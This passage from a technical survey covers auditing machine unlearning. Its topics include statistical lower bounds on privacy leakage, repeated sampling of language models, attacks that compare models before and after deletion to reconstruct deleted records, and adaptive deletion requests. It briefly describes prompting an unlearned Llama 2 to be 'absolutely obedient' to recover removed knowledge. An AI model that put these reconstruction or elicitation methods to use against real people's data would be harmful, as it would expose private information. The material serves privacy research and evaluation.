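Pooling guesses raises the bound greatly. With single-photograph batches, the auditor made 3,000 guesses in each of ten runs. By the formula, a lower bound of 80 requires only about 66% of them to be correct. A one-photograph attack with that accuracy has an advantage of 0.32, which by the swapped-pair bound proves only that ε is at least 0.39. The pooled bound is higher because someone guessing blindly would almost never get 66% of 3,000 guesses right, and the certificate limits how far anyone can improve on blind guessing over the whole set. The auditor can therefore prove a bound of 80 while still being quite unsure about each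 photograph.

The method is restricted to δ = 0, while certified methods that add Gaussian noise usually need a positive δ. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also derived a version for positive δ, but it multiplies δ by the number of possible guesses, which makes it useless with thousands of batches.

A different calculation avoids most of the loss. For each sign vector, take the set of guesses that match it in at least v places, and compare the probability of that set under the true sign vector and under a random one. If p is the probability of v or more correct guesses by luck, then

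$$\Pr[V \ge v] \;\le\; e^{2\varepsilon}\,p + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta.$$

For 1,900 correct guesses out of 3,000, p is less than 10⁻⁴⁰. With ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001, the right-hand side is about 0.0015. A method that scores 80 in the original audit gets more than 1,900 right in at least one of the ten runs. If that certificate held, the probability of this would be at most 1.5%. So a large bound is also evidence against certificates with a small positive δ.

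### Judging batches separately or predicting the whole pattern

Sarmasarkar and colleagues built two auditors. The first evaluates each batch independently. It trains and unlearns 50 calibration models with known sign vectors, then fits two bell curves for each photograph, as U-LiRA does. It adds up the evidence from all photographs in a batch, guesses +1 for the batches with the highest totals and −1 for those with the lowest, and abstains on the others.

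The second auditor predicts the whole sign vector. It does 50 calibration runs for every possible balanced pattern, fits a bell curve to each photograph's confidence under each pattern, and picks the pattern that best fits the model under audit. It can therefore use correlations between batches, such as a batch of dogs leaving a clearer trace when another batch of dogs is absent. Six batches require 1,000 calibration runs. Ten batches have 252 balanced patterns and would require 12,600 runs. With 4,500 batches, the method is infeasible.

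The choice of batch size involves a trade-off, which the researchers measured on gradient ascent using the first auditor:

| Photographs per batch | Number of batches | Highest lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,500 | 90.1 |
| 10 | 450 | 65.2 |
| 100 | 45 | 13.3 |
| 500 | 9 | 1.3 |

All the photographs in a batch share one hidden sign, so larger batches let the auditor combine evidence as a strong adversary does. The bound of 13.3 is what the formula gives for 40 correct guesses out of 40 in all ten runs. For single photographs, the bound of 90.1 corresponds to about 71% of 2,000 guesses being correct. Combining 100 photographs made every guess correct but lowered the bound considerably, because 45 batches have far fewer possible patterns to rule out.

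The number of guesses matters for a similar reason. With single photographs, the bound for gradient ascent rose from 29.6 at 200 guesses to 90.1 at 2,000, then fell to 66.6 at 4,000. Abstaining lets the auditor skip photographs where a guess would be little better than a coin flip, but abstaining too often discards usable evidence.

### Results for heuristic and certified methods

The main CIFAR-100 audits of heuristic methods used single photographs, 3,000 guesses and ten runs. The candidates were a random sample of the training data in one version and came mostly from classes absent from the retain set in the other.

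| Method | Lower bound, random candidates | Lower bound, mostly separate classes |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based step | 142.5 | 10 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 |
| Alternating ascent and descent | 96 to 101 | 0 to 66 |

The Hessian-based method takes a Newton step and adds noise. Its certificate is for convex losses, but Sarmasarkar and colleagues applied the method to a neural network, where the proof does not hold. The failure was visible even without an attack, because the unlearned model labelled 67% of the forget set correctly but only 51% of the test photographs. Ten times as much noise reduced the bound from 142.5 to 0.2 but also reduced test accuracy to 19%.

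The ranking of methods changed with the data. For a small language model trained on Shakespeare's plays, the bound was 16.1 for fine-tuning, 4.2 for the Hessian-based method and 0.17 for gradient ascent. The two higher bounds suggest that the audit could detect some traces in this model, so the low bound for gradient ascent is modest evidence that the method removed the kind of trace this attack can detect.

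The lower bound for certified model clipping, the method of Koloskova and colleagues, was about 0 at every setting, including one with a nominal ε of 100,000. The bounds for rewind-to-delete were also very small. Sarmasarkar and colleagues describe a sharp separation between certified and heuristic methods, but they did not audit the two groups in the same way.

### Why a bound near zero may reflect a weak audit

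For model clipping, the auditor used six batches of 750 photographs and 100 runs. Even if it had predicted every pattern correctly, the formula would have given a lower bound on ε of only about 3.2, so the audit could not have contradicted a nominal ε of 10, let alone 100,000. Gradient ascent's bound of 1.3 with batches of 500 shows that an audit with so few batches can greatly understate a leak.

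The audits used large batches because noise makes the evidence from each photograph so faint that an auditor using small batches would have to guess. Even on a version of clipping with too little noise for a certificate, the first auditor's bound just after the first unlearning step was only 0.11 with batches of 750 and 0.007 with batches of 100.

Clipping may also have worked well. In the setting with a nominal ε of 100,000, the method reduced the length of the parameter vector from as much as 30 to at most 0.225 before fine-tuning. That probably destroyed most of what the network had learned about any photograph. If so, the nominal ε greatly overstates the leak. The result for rewind-to-delete is harder to interpret, because the model reached only about 4% accuracy when trained on the whole dataset at every step, as the proof requires, and so may have learned little that unlearning could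 remove.

An attack is less likely to be weak on simpler problems, because the auditor can compare the models' weights directly. For linear regression with noise added to the trained weights, nominal values of 5, 10 and 20 gave lower bounds of 1.5, 2.5 and 4.4. For a certified Newton step on a convex problem with one weight, nominal values of 5, 100 and 400 gave 0.3, 2.3 and 6.2. These bounds came from a pairwise audit, in which the auditor only has to tell two kinds of model apart. Even with 200,000 test samples, this audit could not have given a bound above about 10.2. With ten runs, a pairwise audit of the neural networks would have given a bound of zero even if every guess had been right.

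The same Newton method got a bound of zero on logistic regression, for a different reason. Before noise was added, the unlearned and retrained weights differed by at most about 0.003% of the limit in the proof, compared with 22% for the one-weight problem. The noise was therefore much larger than necessary, as with the method of Guo and colleagues, and the bound is probably zero more because the proof is cautious than because the attack is poor.

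### Whether retraining would pass the audit

An audit can also fail a method unfairly. The ε audits avoid this because a retrained model contains no information about S, so the auditor can only guess. Auditors who use other measures need to check that retraining passes.

*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) describes an audit that even the retrained model usually failed. The researchers taught models invented facts, then required the unlearned models to stay within fixed limits on two measures, one of them the error on retained facts. Only 3 of 820 candidates passed. But the retrained model passed in only 1 of 45 settings, so failing this audit was not evidence that a method had failed to forget.

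Incidental differences between models can have a similar effect. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which stores running averages of the network's internal signals. A retrained model's averages come from retained data, while an unlearned model's averages are left over from its unlearning run. *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint* (2026) recalculates these averages on retained data for both models and finds that published audit results shift, even though the trained weights and the removed data are unchanged. Most current language models do not use batch normalisation, so this finding does not extend to them.

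*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) first measures how much retrained models differ from one another, to account for ordinary variation. On CIFAR-10, nearly all the unlearning methods fell outside that range on all six measures of the network's internal representations, while an extra retrained model mostly fell inside it. The paper treats a result outside the range as evidence of a difference from retraining, but doesn't treat a result inside it as evidence that there is no difference.

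An unlearned model can differ from a retrained one without leaking private information. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) note in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* that a test for exact equality would count these harmless differences as failures. They propose testing instead whether the unlearned model is closer to a retrained model or to the original. This is a low standard, because a model could be slightly closer to the retrained model than to the original and still reveal much of the forget set.

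Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, object to treating a failed attack as evidence of forgetting. Attackers often train a classifier on ordinary training data and unseen data, then apply it to unlearned data, which may resemble neither. *SMI* instead estimates the share of the forget set's internal features that resemble those of unseen data. But it models these features as a mixture of those from training data and those from unseen data, so it could also misjudge data that resemble neither. It gives a range for sampling error, not a lower bound on ε.

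Audits of language models often test whether a prompt can recover the deleted knowledge. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, questioned a Llama 2 model that other researchers had tried to make forget Harry Potter. They scored its answers by their overlap with the correct ones. The score was 0.97 before unlearning and 0.57 after, but rose to 0.78 when they prompted the model to be absolutely obedient. This is good evidence that the model had kept knowledge it no longer readily gave, but not that the knowledge came from the books, since the model could have learned some of the answers from reviews.

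The overlap score can also mislead. For Phi-3, a smaller language model, it rose from 0.63 before unlearning to between 0.70 and 0.77 after each of the 12 unlearning procedures. Unlearning is unlikely to have taught the model the facts it was meant to remove, so the score probably also reflects changes in the model's wording. A recovered answer can refute a claim that the knowledge is gone, but it cannot be converted into a bound on ε without a retrained model for comparison or a stated error rate.

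## Repeated queries and access to earlier models

The number of draws measures how many data points an adversary may see. An adversary with only one draw can still gain strength by querying the model many times about the same point, comparing the model with an earlier version, or choosing deletion requests after seeing what the model reveals.

### Sampling many answers from a language model

One-draw attacks on image classifiers often query altered copies of a photograph, because the model's answers on the copies can reveal more than its answer on the original. With a language model, an attacker can repeat the same question. The model assigns a probability to every token, a word or part of a word, that could come next. Under greedy decoding it always picks the most probable token, so its answer never changes. Deployed chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities,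 so repeating a question can produce different answers.

Evaluators of unlearning have mostly used greedy decoding, which can miss leaks. If a deleted fact appears in 1% of a model's sampled answers, the greedy answer may omit it, but the probability that the fact appears at least once in 128 samples is 1 − 0.99^128, or about 0.72.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, sampled answers from a Llama 2 model after other researchers had tried to remove its knowledge of Harry Potter. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword, and calculated an upper limit on the leak rate for each question. The model appeared to have kept nothing under greedy decoding, but the limit was above 10% for 38% of the questions.

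A high upper limit on the leak rate doesn't always mean that the rate itself is high, because the limit also depends on the number of samples. If none of n answers leaks, an evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This limit is about 10% for 28 answers and 0.3% for 1,024, the number that Scholten and colleagues sampled in another test. Even at the lower of these limits, there would be a 31% chance of at least one leak in 128 new samples.

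In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measure how leakage grows with repeated sampling. Their metric, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing answer among k samples. To estimate it, they sampled 200 answers per question and averaged the highest score over all possible groups of k. For example, if one of the 200 answers scores 1 for leakage and the rest score 0, a random group of 128 includes the leaking answer with probability 128/200, so leak@128 is 0.64.

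One of their tests used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. They unlearned 20 of the authors from a Llama model with a billion parameters, and scored each answer 1 if it implied the correct one and 0 otherwise. These are some of the results:

| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| NPO with entropy penalty | 0.246 | 0.589 | 0.764 |
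| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| Retraining | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains the model to treat the deleted answers as bad, and BLUR-NPO is a variant of it. Scholten and colleagues' entropy penalty makes the model's answers about the forget set less varied. It did not reduce leakage here, although they had found that it worked well on a different model with a different score. Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, RULE, repeatedly samples answers from the model and expands the forget set with the ones that leak.

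The retrained model reached 0.622 without training on the deleted authors, so it must have guessed many answers correctly. In a separate test on news articles, the researchers asked which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. The correct answer, 669, appeared among 64 samples from the retrained model too. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of a leak unless retrained models rarely produce it.

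NPO exceeds retraining by 0.04 with one answer and by 0.12 with 128, so repeated sampling exposed a larger difference. BLUR-NPO stays below retraining at every number of samples, which gives no sign that it kept more of the facts on average. RULE is so far below retraining that an attacker might identify the deleted authors by the model's unusual failures, unless the model does equally badly on similar authors it never trained on.

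Leak@k also assumes that someone can recognise the most revealing answer. An outsider who asks 128 times for a patient's diagnosis gets a list of candidates and may not know which is true. Sampling is more useful to an attacker who can check each candidate, as with a password. It is also more useful to one who already has the text and only wants to know whether the developer unlearned it, like the adversary in the unlearning sample inference game. If the service reports token probabilities, this adversary can calculate the probability of the text without sampling.

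The definition of the weak adversary sets no fixed limit on queries, so the true one-draw score accounts for repeated sampling. But a measured score does so only if the attack sampled repeatedly. An attack that drew 1,000 texts but checked only one greedy answer for each could miss the leak. A certificate covers any number of samples, but it limits only the difference from retraining. If retrained models have an average leak@128 of 0.622, unlearned models can still average about 0.69 under a certificate with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.

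A developer can reduce this risk by restricting how the service samples. The top-p setting limits the choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p. In the TOFU test, leakage hardly grew with more samples when p was 0.2, even when other settings made the sampling more random. A low p protects only a service that the developer controls, because anyone with the model's weights can choose their own settings. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) combines leak@64 with stronger tests, including one that briefly trains the model on the forget set again. If the model quickly recovers the deleted information, the paper treats this as a sign that unlearning was shallow.

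### Comparing the models before and after unlearning

Suppose a service publishes the average of ten private numbers, 5.0. One person asks for their number to be deleted, and the service publishes the average of the other nine, 4.8. Anyone who saw both averages can calculate that the total fell from 50 to 43.2, so the deleted number was 6.8. This works even though the second average is exactly what retraining would produce and reveals nothing about the deleted number on its own.

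*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed that classifiers have the same problem. The attacker queries the original and unlearned models about one data point, either joins the two outputs or subtracts one from the other, and feeds the result to a classifier trained on pairs of shadow models. Subtracting worked better for models that had overfitted little. For one such model, a decision tree, an ordinary membership inference attack on the original model had an AUC of about 0.5, no better than guessing, while the attack using both models had an AUC of 0.89.

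*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* extends this approach to three groups of data: unlearned, retained and never used. Its attack on TinyImageNet classifiers had an overall F1 score of 95.6%, which here equals accuracy. The developer had used SISA, the sharding scheme of Bourtoule and colleagues for exact unlearning, so the attack did not depend on a failure to unlearn. An ordinary attack on each model separately worked much less well because it did not use the relationship between the two models' outputs on the same point.

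Other attacks recover the deleted record itself. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) shows that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, can completely reveal a deleted example to someone who can only query the model before and after the deletion. Deleting an example can change predictions only in the region where it was the closest, so an attacker can locate it from the predictions that changed.

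Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, worked out a similar attack on linear regression. Let β⁺ be the weights before deletion and β⁻ the weights after full retraining. Let X and **y** be the original training data, and let the deleted record have features x and target t. If C = XᵀX + λI, where λ is the regularisation strength, the two sets of weights satisfy

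$$C\beta^+ = X^\top \mathbf{y} \qquad \text{and} \qquad (C - xx^\top)\,\beta^- = X^\top \mathbf{y} - t\,x.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$C(\beta^+ - \beta^-) = (t - x^\top\beta^-)\,x.$$

The bracket on the right is a single number, the retrained model's error on the deleted record. Multiplying the change in weights by C therefore gives the record's features, up to a scale factor. The attacker does not know C but can estimate it from similar public data. Most linear models include a constant feature equal to 1, which determines the scale. If the calculation gives (1.7, 0.6, 0.05) for age, years of schooling and the constant, dividing by 0.05 gives (34, 12, 1), so the deleted person was 34 and had 12 years of schooling.

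In experiments on US census survey data, Bertran and colleagues reconstructed deleted records almost perfectly from linear regression models. The likelihood-ratio attack on a single model performed close to guessing on the same kind of data, so an evaluator who tested only one version would have found little risk. But the reconstruction needs the parameters of the models from before and after the deletion, and it works best when they differ by one record. If a developer deletes 1,000 records together, the reconstruction gives only a weighted sum of them.

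Language models are harder to invert, but a comparison can still help an attacker to extract text. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, score each possible next token v by

$$\log q(v) = \log p_{\text{after}}(v) + w\left(\log p_{\text{before}}(v) - \log p_{\text{after}}(v)\right).$$

A value of w above 1 exaggerates the change that unlearning made. Suppose the old model gives "flu" a probability of 0.35 and "asthma" 0.30, while the retrained model gives them 0.35 and 0.10. "Flu" is more probable under the old model alone. With w = 2, the scores are proportional to 0.35²/0.35 = 0.35 and 0.30²/0.10 = 0.90, so the attack selects "asthma". The attack also excludes tokens that have very low probability under the old model, which keeps the text coherent.

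The researchers fine-tuned language models on several datasets, then repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of the data. The attacker knew the beginning of each deleted text and tried to reproduce the rest exactly:

| Deleted data | Retrained model only | Old model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News, Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Synthetic medical records | 0% | 14% | 21% |

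Unlearning made the extraction more successful in every case. But much of the risk comes from the old model alone, especially with Llama 2, and no unlearning method can remove data from a copy that someone has already saved.

One-draw and many-draw scores do not cover these attacks, because the adversary in the unlearning sample inference game sees only the unlearned model. Certified removal does not cover them either, because the recomputed average has ε = 0 and still reveals the deleted number. An evaluator could add the original model to the game, but retraining would then no longer guarantee zero advantage. The original model trains on the forget set in one half of a swapped pair and on the test set in the other, so the two halves would no longer cancel. The new score would be a useful measure of what the two models reveal together, but it would no longer measure how close unlearning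 came to retraining.

Training the original model with differential privacy helps because it limits what that model reveals about the deleted record, and an exactly retrained model adds nothing about that record. Chen and colleagues found that differential privacy, or releasing only the predicted label, effectively prevented their attack, but releasing only the highest confidence value did not. For language models, differential privacy may greatly reduce performance. To remove the benefit of comparing the two models, Wu and colleagues had to add so much noise that the model did barely better on the retained data than one without fine-tuning.

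Many deployments never expose both models in enough detail for these attacks. A company may run its classifier internally, return only labels, or process many deletions at once. In the averages example, deleting two numbers together would reveal only their sum. This argument is weaker for models with downloadable weights, since users often keep old versions. Even with a closed service, customers can save the outputs, and an attacker who saved the right ones before the deletion does not need the old model.

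### Requests that depend on earlier models

The forget sets discussed so far do not depend on the model, but people may ask for deletion because of what a model reveals. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of security researchers who publish an attack that exposes one group of people, many of whom then request deletion. Such requests are adaptive, meaning they depend on models the developer has already published.

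Adaptive requests can defeat a method that is exact for any forget set fixed in advance. Gupta and colleagues show this with SISA and a simple model that classifies only its training records correctly. Suppose the data contain 300 pairs of identical records, and the developer assigns the 600 records at random to three shards and trains one model on each. The three models vote on each prediction. About 200 pairs are split between two shards, so two models classify them correctly and the majority vote is right. The other 100 or so pairs are each in a single shard, so only one model classifies them correctly and the majority vote is wrong.

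An adversary who sees only the final predictions asks the developer to delete every record that the vote gets right. The remaining 200 records are all in pairs that share a shard, so the unlearned system gets them all wrong. Retraining would assign them to new shards, and the retrained system would get about two-thirds right. SISA doesn't use records after deleting them, but because the deletion requests depend on the old shard assignments, the assignments of the remaining records are no longer random.

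Gupta and colleagues found the same weakness in neural networks for CIFAR-10 and two other image collections, this time with the individual models public. They guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose model was most confident about it, then deleted the images assigned to half of the shards. With full retraining, the models for those shards would be less accurate than the others half of the time, but under SISA they were less accurate more often. Adding modest noise during training stopped the attack and reduced accuracy only slightly.

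Their theoretical solution is to publish predictions with enough noise to hide the random choices made during training. If the noise satisfies differential privacy with respect to those choices, a guarantee for fixed requests extends to adaptive ones, with somewhat worse parameters. The developer must retrain when the privacy budget runs out. If the total budget is 0.5, each prediction uses 0.01, and δ = 10⁻⁶, their formula allows only 22 predictions. They acknowledge that the constants in their theorem make it uninformative in most realistic settings.

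According to Gupta and colleagues, a method withstands adaptive requests without such a repair if it is deterministic or draws all its randomness after the request arrives. They include the certified removal method of Guo and colleagues in this group. But the version that Tu and colleagues tested adds its noise to the training loss before any request, so that rule does not obviously cover it. Anyone relying on a certificate should check whether its proof allows requests to depend on earlier models. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026), which certifies a whole series of deletions, explicitly assumes that requests do not depend on earlier models.

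The game's one-draw and many-draw scores cannot reveal this problem, because the forget set is chosen at random. A many-draw adversary may adapt its draws and queries to what it has seen, but it cannot choose which data the developer deletes. Testing SISA against adaptive deletion requests would require a different game, in which the adversary sees a published model before the challenger fixes the forget set.

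Adaptive requests can also leak data under perfect retraining. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) models a requester who sees earlier outputs before choosing what to delete next. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the leak with a public message board. Someone deletes Alice's message, then deletes Bob's if Alice had mentioned Bob, or Charlie's if she had not. A later visitor who knows this rule can tell whether Alice had mentioned Bob by seeing which other message is missing, even though nothing Alice wrote is still on the board.

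A deletion can also expose people who did not request it. Suppose a service publishes the median of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9, which is 7, and takes the lower of the two middle values when the count is even. If the person who contributed 9 asks for deletion, the service then publishes 4, which is someone else's value. Cohen and colleagues prove a much stronger result for a specially constructed task, in which the service must answer a different group of questions about the data depending on how many marker records remain. An attacker who contributed the markers deletes them one by one, collects the answers, and reconstructs almost all of the other records. A single release for the same task can be differentially private, so the danger comes from the series of retrained outputs.

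The task is artificial, but the proof applies to every method that matches retraining, including one with a certificate of ε = 0. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose a separate guarantee that protects the people who remain, but not those whose data is deleted. It requires that an attacker could have worked out everything it sees after the deletions from the first output and the deleted values. The recomputed average of the nine remaining people's values meets this requirement, because anyone who knows the first average and the deleted 6.8 can calculate it.

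A developer can prevent deletion requests from depending on a model by keeping it private while collecting all the requests, then publishing only the final version. This also denies an attacker the series of outputs that the reconstruction needs. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a drawback, which is that other people's deletions may cause a model to start repeating someone's personal information. That person can see the change and ask for deletion if the developer keeps accepting requests, but it is too late once the developer has published the final weights.
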